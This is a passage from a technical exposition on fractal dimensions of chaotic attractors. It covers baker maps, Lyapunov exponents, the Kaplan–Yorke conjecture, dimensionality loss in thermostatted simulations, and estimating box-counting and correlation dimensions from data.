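The constant value is misleading because the number of steps is too small for the size of the boxes. The map narrows strips by 1.252 bits per step on average, while the boxes shrink by 1.585 bits each time n increases by 1. After n steps, most strips are therefore still wider than a box. The density inside them is flat only because it was flat at the start. Under the natural measure, these strips have further structure that the boxes are small enough to resolve.

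The size of the error agrees with this explanation. At 1/3 bit per step, n steps give n/3 bits. Dividing this by the resolution of 1.585n bits gives a deficit of 0.2103 and a dimension of 1.7897. But reaching that resolution takes about 1.266n steps on average, which raises the deficit to 0.2663 and lowers the dimension to 1.7337.

D1 is defined using the natural measure, so the number of steps must go to infinity before the boxes shrink. Hoover and colleagues noticed this in their simulations, where the value 0.7897 for the horizontal direction appears only when the number of steps matches the number of threefold divisions, and more steps lower it.

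A second map supports the same explanation. Hoover and Hoover (2020), in *Nonequilibrium Molecular Dynamics, Fractal Phase-Space Distributions, the Cantor Set*, divide the square into three strips of equal width with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Every strip narrows by exactly a factor of 3 at each step, so the strips and the boxes always match. All the methods, including the Kaplan–Yorke formula, give 1.7897 for this map.

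The value 1.7415 is harder to explain, because it comes from following a single orbit for up to a trillion steps. The Hoovers obtained it with boxes of side 3⁻ⁿ, while boxes of side 4⁻ⁿ, 5⁻ⁿ and 7⁻ⁿ pointed to 1.7337. Hoover and colleagues concluded that the map's information dimension appears ill-defined. Hoover and Hoover (2023), in *A Quarter Century of Baker-Map Exploration*, still treat the map as violating the Kaplan–Yorke formula.

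The two families of boxes can't really have different limits. Divide the square into N equal columns, where N is a multiple of 3, and let H(N) be the entropy of the column. The first N/3 columns cover the left strip and the other 2N/3 cover the right strip. Since each strip is a squeezed copy of the whole,

H(N) = 0.918 + (2/3) H(N/3) + (1/3) H(2N/3).

Applying this rule n times to 3ⁿ columns removes every factor of 3 and leaves 0.918n bits plus the average entropy for 2^k columns, where k is typically about n/3. The limit for thirds therefore depends on the limit for halves. If halving the column width adds 0.7337 bits in the long run, dividing it by three adds 0.918 + 0.7337/3 = 1.163 bits, which is again 0.7337 per bit of resolution. A limit of 0.7415 for thirds would require 0.771 for halves, well above what the Hoovers found with powers of 4.

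The rule also suggests why the extrapolation went wrong. Even for the finest grid, with 3¹⁹ columns, the entropy reduces to an average of entropies over grids that typically have around 2⁶ = 64 columns. A trillion steps can determine those entropies very precisely, but 64 columns are too few to show the long-run growth rate.

Fixing either the time or the resolution keeps a score finite. The two methods agree exactly for the map with gaps and p = 0.9, where a uniform starting distribution gains 22.3 bits in 20 steps and the natural measure scores 22.3 bits at ε = 3⁻²⁰. They differ for the Hoovers' area-filling map, which gives 6.7 bits in 20 steps but 8.4 bits at the same resolution.

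### The dimension of the measure or of the set

Farmer and colleagues sort definitions of dimension into those that depend only on distances and those that also depend on how often an orbit visits each region. In their example and in the earlier work they review, definitions of the first kind all give one value, the fractal dimension. Definitions of the second kind all give another, which Farmer and colleagues call the dimension of the natural measure. They consider this second value more important because it is more physically relevant and can usually be calculated from Lyapunov exponents with much less computation.

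The baker map with p = 0.9 supports the point about physical relevance. A plot of a billion successive states would leave about 70% of the map's million strips empty. The box count includes those strips, but a person watching the system would have no evidence that they exist. The Hoovers' map is a stronger example, because it has the same D0 as a baker map that preserves area, namely 2. Only a dimension that depends on visits distinguishes the Hoovers' map, which concentrates its orbits, from the area-preserving map, which doesn't.

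An argument for counting visits doesn't by itself favour D1 over D2. The agreement that Farmer and colleagues found doesn't extend to D2, which is 1.181 for the p = 0.9 map, while D1 is 1.296. Hoover and colleagues prefer D1 because simple changes of coordinates leave it unchanged, whereas they say such changes can alter D2. In fact, D2 is also unchanged if the new coordinates stretch and shrink distances only by bounded factors, but a formula as simple as x³ can alter it. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, both dimensions are 1. The values of x³ crowd so strongly towards 0 that coincidences there dominate the count, and D2 falls to 2/3. D1 is still 1 because x³ has a probability density.

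## Volume contraction, Lyapunov exponents and the Kaplan–Yorke dimension

The dimensions D0, D1 and D2 describe the attractor after states have settled onto it, and computing them from their definitions requires counting boxes. Another way to count bits is to follow a cloud of starting states while the system squeezes it towards the attractor. The rate of squeezing in each direction determines how many bits have accumulated at any time, and often also the final count at a given resolution.

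### Lyapunov exponents

Take a tiny ball of states around a point on an attractor. As long as it stays tiny, a smooth rule turns it into an ellipsoid, longer than the ball in some directions and thinner in others. Farmer, in *Chaotic Attractors of an Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical System* (1982), defines the Lyapunov exponents from the axes of this ellipsoid. For an infinitesimally small ball,

λᵢ = limit of (1/t) ln (length of axis i at time t / its original length) as t goes to infinity.

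There are d exponents, listed from the largest, λ₁, to the smallest. Oseledets's theorem guarantees that these limits exist for almost every state with respect to a chosen invariant measure. The exponents sum to the average growth rate of volume (Young, 2013, *Mathematical theory of Lyapunov exponents*). Different invariant measures can have different exponents, and the ones that matter here are those of the natural measure.

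For Lorenz's equations the exponents are 0.906, 0 and −14.57. The first is the rate at which neighbouring orbits separate. The second is zero because it describes separation along the direction of motion, and two states on the same orbit, one slightly ahead of the other, neither separate nor merge in the long run. Apart from rounding, the three exponents sum to the divergence of the flow, −13.67.

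To calculate Lyapunov exponents, a program follows an orbit together with several arrows that show how nearby states move relative to it. Without correction, all the arrows would turn towards the direction of fastest stretching, so the program regularly resets them to be perpendicular and of length one, and records how much each has stretched or shrunk since the last reset.

### Bits gained per unit of time

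Each time the flow halves the volume around a state, the base-2 logarithm of the probability density there rises by one. Differential entropy is minus the average of this logarithm, so a smooth cloud of states loses entropy at the average rate

−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / ln 2 bits per unit of time.

In Lorenz's system, a cloud of states loses 19.7 bits of entropy per time unit from the start, because the contraction is uniform. In other systems the rate can vary at first, but it settles to the average given by the Lyapunov exponents as the orbits approach the attractor. If a map sends several states to the same place, their densities add, and the cloud loses more entropy than the exponents indicate.

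The score is finite at any finite time, but the rate alone sets no limit on its growth. It stops growing only when the squeezing produces structure finer than the chosen resolution.

### The Kaplan–Yorke dimension

Kaplan and Yorke found a way to combine the exponents into a dimension. Let j be the largest number of leading exponents whose sum is not negative. Then

D_KY = j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ) / |λⱼ₊₁|.

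D_KY is 0 if all the exponents are negative, and d if the sum of all d exponents is not negative. For the Lorenz attractor, j is 2, so D_KY = 2 + 0.906/14.57 = 2.062.

Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, interpret the Kaplan–Yorke dimension as the dimension of a small ball whose volume neither grows nor shrinks on average. On the Lorenz attractor, the area of a small piece of surface can grow at rate 0.906, while the volume of a small solid ball shrinks at rate 13.67. An object of dimension 2 + s would grow at rate 0.906 − 14.57s, which is zero when s is 0.062, so the Kaplan–Yorke dimension is 2.062.

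A covering argument connects the formula to bits. Suppose a cloud fills the Lorenz basin and the resolution is 20 bits per axis. The system stretches the cloud by 1.31 bits per time unit in one direction and squeezes it by 21.02 bits per time unit in another. After 0.95 time units, the cloud is only one box wide in the squeezed direction. It has become a folded sheet whose area has grown by 1.24 bits, so covering it takes about 2^(40 + 1.24) boxes. The basin contains 2^60 boxes, so the score is 60 − 41.24 ≈ 18.8 bits.

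The system keeps squeezing the sheet after that, but covering a sheet thinner than a box still takes a full layer of boxes. The sheet also keeps stretching, but the folds put new parts of it into boxes that already contain other parts. The score therefore levels off at about 18.8 bits, or (3 − 2.062) × 20. At 40 bits of resolution, it would level off at 37.5 bits after about 1.9 time units.

The timing is only approximate, because exponents are averages over infinitely long times and an orbit may stretch more or less than average during its first time unit. These fluctuations matter less at finer resolutions, because those take longer to reach.

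The same calculation works for the maps considered so far and for the Hénon map. The Hénon map shrinks every area to 0.3 of its size at each step, and its positive exponent is numerically estimated at about 0.42, or 0.60 bits. Milnor's circle attracts nearby orbits at rate 2, or 2.89 bits per time unit. The table gives all rates in bits.

| System | Exponents | Bits gained per time unit or step | Time to reach 20 bits of resolution | D_KY | Final score |
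|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milnor's limit cycle | 0, −2.89 | 2.89 | 6.9 | 1 | 20 |
| Lorenz | 1.31, 0, −21.02 | 19.7 | 0.95 | 2.062 | 18.8 |
| Hénon map | 0.60, −2.34 | 1.74 | 8.5 | 1.26 | 14.8 |
| Baker map with gaps, p = 0.9 | 0.469, −1.585 | 1.116 | 12.6 | 1.296 | 14.1 |
| Baker map with gaps, p = 0.5 | 1, −1.585 | 0.585 | 12.6 | 1.631 | 7.4 |
| Hoovers' area-filling map | 0.918, −1.252 | 0.333 | 16.0 | 1.734 | 5.3 |

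In every row, the final score is the rate multiplied by the time. Each of these systems has only one contracting direction, so its dimension deficit is the total contraction rate divided by the contraction rate in that direction. The total rate and the dimension therefore describe the same contraction. The score initially grows at a speed set by the total rate, then stops at a value set by the dimension.

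### Several contracting directions

When a system contracts in more than one direction, each direction adds bits only until the width along it reaches ε. Consider a fixed point in three dimensions that attracts orbits at 20, 2 and 1 bits per time unit in three perpendicular directions. The score initially rises by 23 bits per time unit. At 20 bits of resolution, the fastest direction stops adding bits after one time unit, and the score then rises by only 3 bits per unit. The second direction stops after 10 units and the last after 20, bringing the total to 60 bits. A slower fixed point would reach the same score later.

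For a chaotic attractor, stretching offsets some of this gain. Write L for log₂(1/ε), and measure the exponents in bits. The strongest contractions finish first. The count keeps rising as long as the exponents of the unfinished directions have a negative sum, so by the definition of j it rises until direction j + 1 is finished, at time T = L/|λⱼ₊₁|. By then, d − j directions have each added L bits, and the other j have together subtracted (λ₁ + … + λⱼ)T. The total is

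(d − j)L − (λ₁ + … + λⱼ)L / |λⱼ₊₁| = (d − D_KY) log₂(1/ε).

If we continued this calculation past time T, the score would fall, because the remaining directions stretch the cloud at least as much as they squeeze it. The cloud does not really grow, but the calculation starts to count the same boxes several times because it treats every folded piece as if it needed its own boxes. The calculation gives an upper limit on the number of boxes at each moment, and this limit is lowest at T. The true score can be higher if the pieces share more boxes than the calculation allows for.

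### The conjecture and the cases that mathematicians have proved

According to Gröger and Hunt (2013), in *Coupled skinny baker's maps and the Kaplan-Yorke conjecture*, Kaplan and Yorke conjectured in 1979 that D_KY equals the box-counting dimension of the attractor for typical systems. Later papers replaced this with dimensions of the natural measure, usually the information dimension, so the conjecture now reads

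D1 = D_KY.

The Kaplan–Yorke conjecture doesn't specify which systems it covers or what "typical" means. It does require a physical measure, because the equation can fail badly for other invariant measures. In the baker map with p = 0.9, an orbit that stays at the bottom-left fixed point has exponents of 0.152 and −1.585 bits per step. The formula gives a dimension of 1.096, although the orbit is a single point. At the top-right fixed point, stretching outweighs squeezing, so the formula gives 2.

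In two dimensions, Lai-Sang Young proved the conjecture in 1982 for smooth invertible maps with an SRB measure, in *Dimension, entropy and Lyapunov exponents*. Her theorem covers every ergodic measure (one that does not split into separate invariant parts) with one positive and one negative exponent. If h is its entropy rate, its dimension is

h/λ₁ + h/|λ₂|.

In her 2013 review, Young explains the idea with a map that stretches equally in all directions at rate λ. States that stay close to a given orbit for n steps must start in a ball whose radius is proportional to e^(−λn). By the definition of entropy rate, such a ball has probability of about e^(−hn). A ball of radius δ therefore has probability of about δ^(h/λ), and the exponent h/λ is the dimension. In the theorem, the first term comes from following orbits forwards in time and the second from following them backwards.

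For an SRB measure, h equals λ₁, so the first term is 1 and the formula becomes D_KY. For other measures, the formula gives a different value from D_KY. For example, when p is 0.9, the baker map has an invariant measure that visits both slabs equally often. Under this measure, the entropy rate is 1 bit per step and the positive exponent is 1.737, so the dimension is 1/1.737 + 1/1.585 = 1.21, whereas D_KY is 2. *Dimensions and entropies for an expansive homeomorphism* (2025) starts from Young's formula and gives similar results for systems that need not be smooth.

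Ledrappier and Young extended the formula to more dimensions by giving each exponent its own *partial dimension* δᵢ. This is between 0 and the number of directions that share the exponent. The partial dimensions in the stretching directions satisfy

h = sum of λᵢδᵢ over the positive exponents.

Running the map backwards gives the same equation for the contracting directions, with |λᵢ| in place of λᵢ. A full contracting direction, with partial dimension 1, contributes |λᵢ| bits per step, and the contributions from all the contracting directions must total h. For an SRB measure without zero exponents, h is the sum of the positive exponents, and the stretching directions are all full. The largest possible dimension is D_KY, which comes from filling the most weakly contracting directions first, because they add the least to the total per unit of dimension.

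D_KY is therefore an upper limit on the dimension of such a measure, and the conjecture is in effect that typical systems reach it. The two-dimensional case has a simple theorem because, with only one contracting direction, there is only one way to distribute the entropy.

Adding the partial dimensions to get the dimension of the whole measure requires a further theorem. Barreira, Pesin and Schmeling proved in 1999 that a measure with no zero Lyapunov exponents has an *exact dimension*, meaning that the probability of a small ball scales as the same power of its radius around almost every state. They assumed slightly more smoothness than a continuous first derivative. *Ledrappier-Young entropy formula for C^1 diffeomorphisms with dominated splitting Part 2* (2026) proves the same result with only a continuous first derivative, provided the stretching and contracting directions stay clearly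 separated and the measure has an exact dimension along each.

### Upper limits on the dimension of the set

The box-counting dimension of the attractor can exceed D_KY because it counts regions that orbits rarely visit. To bound it, we need to know the stretching everywhere on the attractor, not just the average along typical orbits. Douady and Oesterlé proved in 1980 that if a smooth map shrinks volumes of dimension k + s at every point of the attractor, the attractor's Hausdorff dimension is at most k + s. Later authors proved similar bounds for box-counting dimension.

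For the baker map with p = 0.5, every point has the same exponents, and the method gives the correct D0, 1.631. For p = 0.9, the upper slab stretches tenfold but contracts only threefold, so the method gives 2, although D0 is still 1.631.

The Lorenz attractor has a similar problem because it contains the steady state at the origin, where the exponents are 11.83, −2.67 and −22.83. The Kaplan–Yorke formula gives 2.40 at that point, so any upper bound on the dimension based on the worst point must be at least 2.40. A bound of 2.40 leaves a deficit of 0.60, which guarantees only 12 bits at 20 bits of resolution, compared with 18.8 for typical orbits. Gröger and Hunt mention a related conjecture by Farmer, Ott and Yorke that the set's dimension equals D_KY only when every point on the attractor has the same exponents.

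### Two systems side by side

The conjecture fails for a system made of two independent parts. Take two baker maps, each stretching twofold, and let the first squeeze threefold and the second ninefold. Together they act on a four-dimensional state space. The information dimensions of independent parts add up, so

D1 = (1 + 0.631) + (1 + 0.315) = 2.946.

The Lyapunov exponents of the combined system are 1, 1, −1.585 and −3.170 bits per step. The first three sum to 0.415, so the Kaplan–Yorke dimension is D_KY = 3 + 0.415/3.170 = 3.131. At 20 bits of resolution, the true score is 21.1 bits, while the score calculated from D_KY is 17.4 bits.

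The covering argument explains the missing 3.7 bits. No single stopping time works for both maps. When strips in the second map have shrunk to the width of a box, strips in the first are still much wider, and the covering treats them as solid even though boxes of this size could resolve gaps inside them. Iterating until those gaps appear doesn't help, because by then the second map would have put several strips into the same box, and the covering would count them separately. In terms of the entropy budget, the first map would have to fill its contracting direction with entropy that only the second map produces.

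Two completely independent systems are atypical, so Gröger and Hunt asked whether coupling them restores the equality. They let one baker map drive the other by adding a smooth function of the first map's state to the second map's contracting coordinate. This leaves all four exponents, and therefore D_KY, unchanged. Whether the equality is restored depends on which map drives the other.

If the map that squeezes threefold drives the one that squeezes ninefold, D1 stays at 2.946 for every coupling function. If the ninefold map drives the threefold one, D1 rises to 3.131 for a *prevalent* set of coupling functions ("prevalent" is the equivalent of "almost all" in a space of functions). If both maps squeeze equally, D1 equals D_KY with or without coupling.

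The direction of the coupling matters because it determines how far nearby states are shifted relative to each other. If the ninefold map drives, two states that differ by a small distance δ in its contracting coordinate were about 9ᵏδ apart k steps ago, and the coupling shifted the threefold map's coordinate by correspondingly different amounts. The threefold map has since reduced this difference by a factor of 3ᵏ, leaving about 3ᵏδ. The earliest steps that still matter therefore contribute most, and the total is about √δ. States a millionth apart in the driving coordinate end up about a thousandth apart in the other. These large relative shifts slide copies of the gappy pattern across one another until they fill the gaps. If the threefold map drives instead, the difference from k steps ago is only about 3ᵏδ/9ᵏ, so old shifts fade and the total is proportional to δ, which is too mild a distortion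 to change a dimension.

Some coupling functions don't raise the dimension even in the favourable direction, because a change of coordinates removes their effect. Gröger and Hunt conjecture that coupling in both directions gives D1 = D_KY for prevalent pairs of functions. They also expect the inequality to persist in many other systems where one part drives another without feedback.

In this example, coupling can change the score from 21.1 bits to 17.4 without changing any Lyapunov exponent, so the exponents alone do not determine the size of a target.

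### Whether failure could be typical

Marin, Bonetto and Corsi (2024), in *Analiticity of the Lyapunov exponents of perturbed toral automorphisms*, suggest that the conjecture may fail for a whole neighbourhood of systems. They start with two independent chaotic maps of a torus, each of which nearly preserves area. Suppose one has exponents of 1.9 and −2 bits per step and the other 0.9 and −1. Each contracts area by 0.1 bits per step. Young's theorem applies to each map separately, and adding the results gives

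D1 = 4 − 0.1/2 − 0.1/1 = 3.85.

The Kaplan–Yorke formula divides the total contraction by the strongest rate, so D_KY = 4 − 0.2/2 = 3.9.

Marin and colleagues prove that, when the exponents are all different, they vary smoothly under small changes to the maps, including changes that couple the maps. D_KY therefore stays close to 3.9. If D1 also varies continuously, it stays close to 3.85, and the two dimensions remain unequal for every sufficiently small change. The failure of D1 = D_KY would then be typical, at least near this example.

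The argument depends on the continuity of D1, which Marin and colleagues did not prove, although they think they can. In Gröger and Hunt's maps, arbitrarily weak couplings make D1 jump from 2.946 to 3.131. This is a reason to doubt continuity, but it doesn't settle the question, because those maps cut their state space and torus maps don't. If the two torus maps are identical and change in the same way, D1 and D_KY agree. Marin and colleagues therefore conjecture that the equality may depend on this kind of symmetry.

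Ledrappier and Young proved the conjecture in 1988 for certain systems that apply randomly chosen maps one after another. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) reports that there is still no general proof for deterministic systems, but describes D_KY as the standard practical estimate whenever the exponents are available. *Chaotic Dynamics and Fractal Geometry in Ring Lattice Systems* (2024) found D_KY to be within 5% of the estimated box-counting dimension for rings of model neurons. This agreement supports the formula for the systems tested, but a discrepancy like the one between 3.85 and 3.9 would easily fit within a 5% margin.

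### Chaos in many dimensions

The practical advantage of D_KY is greatest in systems with too many dimensions for box-counting. Farmer studied an equation that Mackey and Glass had proposed for the production of blood cells:

dx/dt = 0.2x(t − τ) / (1 + x(t − τ)¹⁰) − 0.1x(t).

The rate of change of x depends on the value of x a time τ earlier. Predicting the future therefore requires all the values of x over an interval of length τ, so the state space has infinitely many dimensions, but the attractor can still have a small dimension. At τ = 17, the four largest Lyapunov exponents are 0.007, 0, −0.071 and −0.15, and D_KY is 2.10.

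Farmer used this equation to compare the Kaplan–Yorke formula with one that Mori had proposed, which divides the sum of the positive exponents by the sum of all the negative ones. The two formulas agree for flows in three dimensions. For this equation, the negative exponents have an infinite sum, so Mori's formula always gives a whole number. At τ = 17, Farmer measured a box-counting dimension of 2.13 ± 0.03, close to the Kaplan–Yorke value of 2.10 and well away from Mori's value of 2. At τ = 23, he measured 2.76 ± 0.06, while Kaplan–Yorke gave 2.82 and Mori again gave 2. For larger delays, he could not generate enough points to finish the box count.

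The exponents remained computable. As τ increased to about 350, D_KY rose roughly linearly from 2 to about 20. The number of positive exponents grew, but each one shrank in proportion to 1/τ, so the entropy rate stayed roughly constant and the motion did not become less predictable per unit of time.

These results are hard to express as a single number of bits. The deficit d − D_KY is infinite because d is infinite. Farmer's simulation at τ = 300 replaced the continuous interval with 6,000 samples, which gives a score of roughly 120,000 bits at 20 bits of resolution. Doubling the number of samples would double the score but barely change the attractor's dimension. The contraction rate also grows without limit as the number of samples increases. Dummy variables cause the same problem, but the extra variables here are a legitimate part of the simulation.

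Engelken and colleagues calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of randomly connected neural networks. Each of N units decays towards zero with time constant τ while receiving input from the others, and a parameter g sets the strength of the connections. In large networks, activity dies out when g is below 1 and becomes chaotic when g is above 1. In networks of 1,000 units, the attractor's dimension rose with g to a peak of less than 10% of N. For a fixed g, the dimension grew in proportion to N. Pairs of units had nearly uncorrelated activity, so a method that uses only pairwise correlations can miss much of this structure.

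The average Lyapunov exponent is −1/τ for every connection strength g, because stronger connections redistribute the contraction among directions without changing the total. A network of 1,000 units therefore gains about 1,440 bits per time constant, whether it settles to rest or becomes chaotic. At 20 bits of resolution, the resting state scores 20,000 bits and an attractor of dimension 100 scores 18,000, but we can't infer this difference from the contraction rate.

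### Dimensionality loss in physics

Physicists who simulate steady flows of heat or momentum have used the dimension deficit, which they call *dimensionality loss*, to express how rare the resulting states are. Such simulations need a thermostat to remove heat. A common one adds a friction force −ζp to each momentum p and adjusts ζ to keep the temperature T steady. For each momentum coordinate, the friction contracts volume at rate ζ and removes heat at an average rate of ζkT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing the heat rate by kT gives ζ, so the contraction rate equals the rate at which the thermostat removes entropy, in units of k.

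One watt of heat at 300 kelvin corresponds to a phase-space contraction rate of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second. If the strongest contraction rates are around 10¹³ per second, typical of molecular motion, the dimensionality loss is about 24 million. That is a tiny fraction of the more than 10²³ dimensions in a piece of ordinary matter. But at resolution ε, the steady state occupies only a fraction of roughly ε^24,000,000 of the states available at equilibrium.

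In 1987, Brad Holian, William Hoover and Harald Posch used this rarity to explain how reversible equations can produce irreversible behaviour. Reversing every velocity in a steady flow gives a state in which heat would run from cold to hot. The equations allow this motion, and the reversed states are as rare as the forward ones. But the reversed motion's exponents have the opposite signs, so volumes around it expand and the slightest error drives the system away from it, whereas the forward states attract nearby orbits.

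Friction with an adjustable ζ is not a real force, so the loss might be an artefact of the thermostat. Hoover and Posch, with Kenichiro Aoki and Dimitri Kusnezov, responded to this objection in 2002 with a model of heat conduction in which the loss exceeded the number of dimensions needed to describe the thermostats. In a 2004 study of larger heat-conducting lattices, Posch and Hoover found losses up to four times that number, nearly all in the coordinates and momenta of the ordinary particles. The thermostat's own variables therefore do not account for the loss, but the loss can still depend on the kind of thermostat. One that adds random noise can give a smooth distribution with no loss if we average over the noise.

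The word "rare" can mislead close to equilibrium, where the attractor can come arbitrarily near every state, as it does in the Hoovers' area-filling map. Its box-counting dimension is then d, so the loss concerns only how often orbits visit different states. A sufficiently coarse measurement may not reveal any loss.

Physical measurements usually involve only a few variables, which weakens the case further. Bonetto, Kupiainen and Lebowitz proved in 2005, for lattices of weakly coupled chaotic maps, that the distribution of a single map's state is smooth unless the coupling satisfies a special condition. The fractal structure exists only in the joint distribution of many variables. Someone who measures a heat current or the velocity of one particle could therefore see a smooth distribution, even if the distribution of the full state has lost millions of dimensions.

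## Estimating the dimensions from data

The Kaplan–Yorke formula needs Lyapunov exponents, which are hard to calculate accurately without the equations. Someone with only a record of measurements must instead count the boxes that the recorded points occupy or the pairs of points that lie close together. Either method gives a slope measured at coarse resolutions, which is then extended to finer ones because counting directly soon becomes impractical. At 20 bits of resolution, the Lorenz attractor meets more than two trillion boxes, but a record of a billion states can occupy at most a billion of them.

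### Counting boxes

We count the occupied boxes, N(ε), by dividing each point's coordinates by the box side ε and rounding down. Points that give the same whole numbers share a box, so N(ε) is the number of different results. We repeat this with smaller boxes and plot log N(ε) against log(1/ε). The slope of the straight part estimates D0, the box-counting dimension. To estimate D1, the information dimension, we also record the share of points in each box and use the slope of the entropy of those shares against log(1/ε).

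*Estimación de la dimensión de Hausdorff por dimensión de conteo por cajas* (2024) gives box counts for the Hénon attractor. The last column is the slope between each row and the one above.

| Box side | Boxes | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 177 | |
| 1/16 | 433 | 1.29 |
| 1/32 | 1,037 | 1.26 |
| 1/64 | 2,467 | 1.25 |
| 1/128 | 5,763 | 1.22 |

A straight line fitted to all five counts has a slope of 1.256, but the slope falls from row to row. One possible cause is that a finite record misses boxes that orbits rarely visit, and misses more of them as the boxes shrink. Eventually every recorded point has its own box, so the count stops growing and the slope drops to zero. Binnie and colleagues point out that a finite set of data has no dimension of its own, since we can always draw a curve through all the points. The dimension is a property of the distribution that produced them.

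### Rebuilding states from one measurement

Experimenters often record a single quantity, such as a voltage, although the system's state has several coordinates. The Hénon map shows why one quantity can be enough to estimate the dimension. Its second coordinate, v, is 0.3 times the previous value of its first coordinate, u, so two successive readings of u give the whole state. Plotting each reading against the one before draws the attractor stretched in one direction, which doesn't change its dimension.

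In general, we replace each reading by a *delay vector*, a list of m readings taken at regular intervals:

(x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ), …, x(t − (m − 1)τ)).

Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, for typical systems and measurements, each state has a unique delay vector if the vector includes enough delays. According to Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues in *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021), m only has to exceed D0 to get the right dimension. They tested this on the Hénon–Heiles system, a frictionless model with four coordinates in which energy conservation confines each orbit to three dimensions. Their estimates from a record of one coordinate settled near 3 once m was at least 4.

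The delay τ must be long enough that the m readings differ, since nearly equal readings put the points close to a diagonal line, but short enough that chaos does not make the readings look unrelated. A common choice is the delay at which the mutual information between successive readings (the number of bits that one gives about the other) reaches its first minimum. Grassberger (2007), in *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, argues that m and τ have no separate best values and that only the total time the vector spans matters. His only general advice is to avoid settings at which the estimated dimension has a local minimum, because they fail to resolve some of the motion.

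### Counting close pairs

The standard way to estimate D2, the correlation dimension, is the algorithm that Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia published in 1983:

1. Build the delay vectors.
2. Measure the distance between every two vectors, skipping pairs recorded within w steps of each other.
3. For each ε, let C(ε) be the share of the remaining pairs that are closer than ε.
4. Plot log C(ε) against log ε and find a range of scales over which the curve is straight. Its slope there estimates D2.
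5. Repeat with larger m until the slope stops changing.

Counting pairs makes better use of a short record than counting boxes does. Ten thousand points make about 50 million pairs, so C(ε) can be as small as one in 50 million, whereas the share of points in an occupied box can't be smaller than one in 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, this nearly doubles the usable range. This makes D2 easier to measure than D1, though Grassberger considers D1 more interesting for some theoretical purposes.

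The gap of w steps is called the Theiler window. Suppose we sample a Lorenz orbit every 0.01 time units. The readings just before and after each reading lie along a short, almost straight piece of the same orbit, so the number of them within ε is proportional to ε. The number of neighbours from other passes of the orbit is roughly proportional to ε^2.05. As ε shrinks, the neighbours from the same pass come to outnumber the others and pull the slope towards 1. With w = 100 and 10,000 readings, the window removes these same-pass pairs by excluding only 2% of all pairs.

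According to Grassberger, ignoring such correlations in time has been one of the most common reasons for wrong claims of low dimension. He recommends plotting how far apart in time the close pairs are. If they cluster at short separations, the estimate is suspect. A window can't fix this for a record that drifts throughout, because too many of the close pairs are then close only because they are near in time.

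The slope also depends on the range of scales. When ε is larger than the attractor, every pair counts as close and the curve is flat. When ε is very small, too few pairs remain. People usually pick the straight part between these limits by eye. *Towards automated extraction and characterization of scaling regions in dynamical systems* describes this as subjective and open to confirmation bias. It instead fits a line between every pair of endpoints, gives more weight to long and accurate fits, and takes the most common slope. Datseris and colleagues use a simpler rule that joins neighbouring segments of similar slope and keeps the longest stretch. They warn that their rule always finds a straight region, even in data where none is meaningful. JuliaDynamics' *Fractal Dimension*, the manual for a software library, likewise tells users to be careful with the number its automatic function returns.

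### Measured values for Hénon and Lorenz

The Hénon and Lorenz attractors are the usual test cases. Most of the Hénon values below come from four works. *Event-by-event Analysis Methods and Applications to Relativistic Heavy-ion Collision Data* quotes D0 and D1 from earlier literature. *Using Correlation Integrals to Characterize 3D Stellar Orbits* repeats the pair count. *On topological data analysis for structural dynamics* (2022) uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links joining all the points. *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software* computes the Kaplan–Yorke dimension, D_KY, for both systems.

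| Attractor | Quantity | Value | Method or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hénon | D0 | about 1.28 | quoted in *Event-by-event Analysis Methods and Applications to Relativistic Heavy-ion Collision Data* |
| Hénon | D0 | 1.256 | line through the five box counts above |
| Hénon | D1 | about 1.258 | quoted in *Event-by-event Analysis Methods and Applications to Relativistic Heavy-ion Collision Data* |
| Hénon | D2 | 1.21 ± 0.01 | pair counting |
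| Hénon | D2 | 1.25 ± 0.02 | Grassberger and Procaccia's accepted value |
| Hénon | fractal dimension | 1.256 ± 0.045 | minimum spanning tree, 2,000 points |
| Hénon | D_KY | 1.258 | Lyapunov exponents |
| Lorenz | D0 | 2.063 | Viswanath, from periodic orbits |
| Lorenz | D2 | 2.05 ± 0.01 | Grassberger and Procaccia, pair counting |
| Lorenz | D_KY | 2.062 | Lyapunov exponents |

For the Lorenz attractor's D1, the natural estimate is 2.062, from the conjecture that D1 equals D_KY.

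The two values of D2 for the Hénon attractor differ by four times the error quoted for the lower one. Grassberger and Procaccia themselves got 1.21 from pair counting and attributed the discrepancy to a systematic error caused by uneven sampling of the attractor. An error bar from a straight-line fit measures how closely the fitted points follow the line, so it can't reveal this kind of error.

Other chaotic flows give much less precise results. In *A comparison of correlation and Lyapunov dimensions*, Chlouverakis and Sprott (2004) list D2 and D_KY for 21 cases in three dimensions. They used at least two trillion pairs for each estimate of D2, yet most of the errors are between 0.1 and 0.2. In six cases D2 came out above D_KY, which should be impossible if D1 equals D_KY, and one estimate was 3.013 in a three-dimensional space. Chlouverakis and Sprott blame numerical uncertainty.

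Part of the trouble is that the slope can converge very slowly. For many attractors, Chlouverakis and Sprott write, the pair count has the form

log C(ε) = A + D2 log ε + B log(−log ε),

with B typically between 0 and 1. If B is 0.5, the slope at 7 bits of resolution is 0.10 too low. It is still 0.036 too low at 20 bits, and getting within 0.01 takes 72 bits. Fitting the extra term should remove this bias, but Datseris and colleagues advise against doing so in practice, because with noisy data it can push the estimate above the dimension of the state space.

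### How many points a dimension needs

Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle derived a limit on the dimension that pair counting can detect. N points make about N²/2 pairs, and the share of pairs closer than a fraction ρ of the attractor's size is roughly ρ^D2. To find any pairs at that distance, N²ρ^D2 must be at least about 1, so

largest measurable D2 = 2 log N / log(1/ρ).

If the straight part of the curve is to extend down to a tenth of the attractor's size, ρ is 0.1, and the limit is 5.4 for 500 points, 6 for 1,000, 8 for 10,000 and 10 for 100,000. The Mackey–Glass equation with a delay of about 350, whose D_KY is about 20, would need 10 billion points.

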